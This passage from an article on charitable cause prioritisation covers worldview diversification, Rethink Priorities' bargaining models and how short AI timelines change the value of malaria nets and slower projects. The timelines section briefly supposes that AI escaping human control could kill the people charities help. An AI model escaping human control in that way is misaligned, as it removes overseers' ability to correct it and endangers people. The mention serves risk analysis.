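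Coefficient Giving makes funding decisions in stages rather than relying on one uncertain number. According to its page *Cost-Effectiveness*, it first recommends how to divide money among the causes that seem most promising, based on their potential impact, and then looks for the grants with the highest expected impact per dollar within each cause. It acknowledges that its estimates are never exact, and it uses different methods for programmes with measurable results than for research or advocacy.

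Some funders go further and set aside a separate budget for each moral view they find plausible, such as one for people alive today, one for animals and one for future generations. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, named this approach worldview diversification. Separate budgets let each programme build up expertise, and they limit the damage if one view turns out to be wrong. But they can also mean saving fewer lives in expectation. On the example's figures, moving $10 million from nets to safety research would save about 36,000 more lives in expectation, and a funder who refuses has decided not to rely on those figures. Rethink Priorities also objects to fixed shares, because the best opportunities fill up as the budget grows, which changes the best split.

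Rethink Priorities' own model includes bargaining between worldviews, which can change how a funder divides money between safety research and nets. For instance, a funder might give a 20% chance to the view in the example, that a dollar for safety research does 21 times as much good as a dollar for nets, and an 80% chance to the view that safety research achieves nothing. Maximising expected value puts all the money into safety research, since 20% of 21 is more than one. With the same probabilities, Nash bargaining puts only 16% there. It chooses the split with the highest product of the two views' gains, each raised to the power of its probability. Both results leave out diminishing returns. Rethink Priorities uses six such methods and averages their results, because nobody has shown which is right.

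### How short timelines affect the other causes

The value of nets may also depend on when transformative AI arrives, although the comparison with them treats it as fixed. *Do short AI timelines make other cause areas useless?* examines three arguments for this dependence. Well-behaved AI might soon solve the problems that other charities work on. AI that escapes human control might kill the people those charities help. Or the world might change so much that today's plans stop making sense.

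How much these arguments matter depends on how quickly a project pays off. One commenter on the piece notes that malaria nets last only about three years. The table shows how much of a project's expected value remains, assuming the project becomes worthless as soon as transformative AI arrives. It uses the yearly chances of that arrival from the previous section.

| Yearly chance of arrival | Nets that protect for three years | A project that pays off after ten years |
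|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (expert panel) | 97% | 84% |
| 13% (Greenblatt) | 82% | 25% |
| 31% (Lifland and colleagues, low end) | 60% | 2% |

Even the shortest timeline raises the cost of saving a life with nets only from $5,500 to about $9,200. That changes the comparison with AI research far less than the disagreement about what the research achieves. The timeline matters much more for slow projects, such as a campaign to change how a country farms animals. (The table leaves out the chance that the children saved by nets will later die in an AI catastrophe. If that chance is 10%, nets lose up to another tenth of their value.)

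The assumption that other work becomes worthless once AI arrives is also too strong. AI might find a way to make cultured meat cheaply, but companies would still need to build the factories, and customers and lawmakers might resist. Companies could also use AI to make factory farming more profitable and expand it. A campaign to ban a harmful farming technology before AI makes it practical would then be worth more than it appears today. Another of the piece's examples is restricting the ingredients for biological weapons. Few people now know how to make such weapons, so the restrictions add only some protection, but they would matter much more if AI supplied the knowledge.

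A critic in the comments accepts most of this but thinks it misses the main reason to prefer AI work, which is that AI matters more than the alternatives even if they keep all their value. The reply was that this isn't true of every project, and that proving it would take a full comparison of costs and effects. Such a comparison would depend on the calculation above, whose inputs are invented.

When it launched its fund, Rethink Priorities cut the value of everything except AI safety by 40% to account for AI. Davis said the figure came from his own judgement and informal conversations with several people, some at AI companies. Raising the cut to 90% gave AI safety little more money, because long shots still scored poorly under cautious worldviews. Total funding for catastrophic risks fell, because the cut also applied to work on pandemics and nuclear weapons. The current version in *Methodology*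 gives each fund its own multiplier, which can be above one if AI makes that fund's work more valuable.
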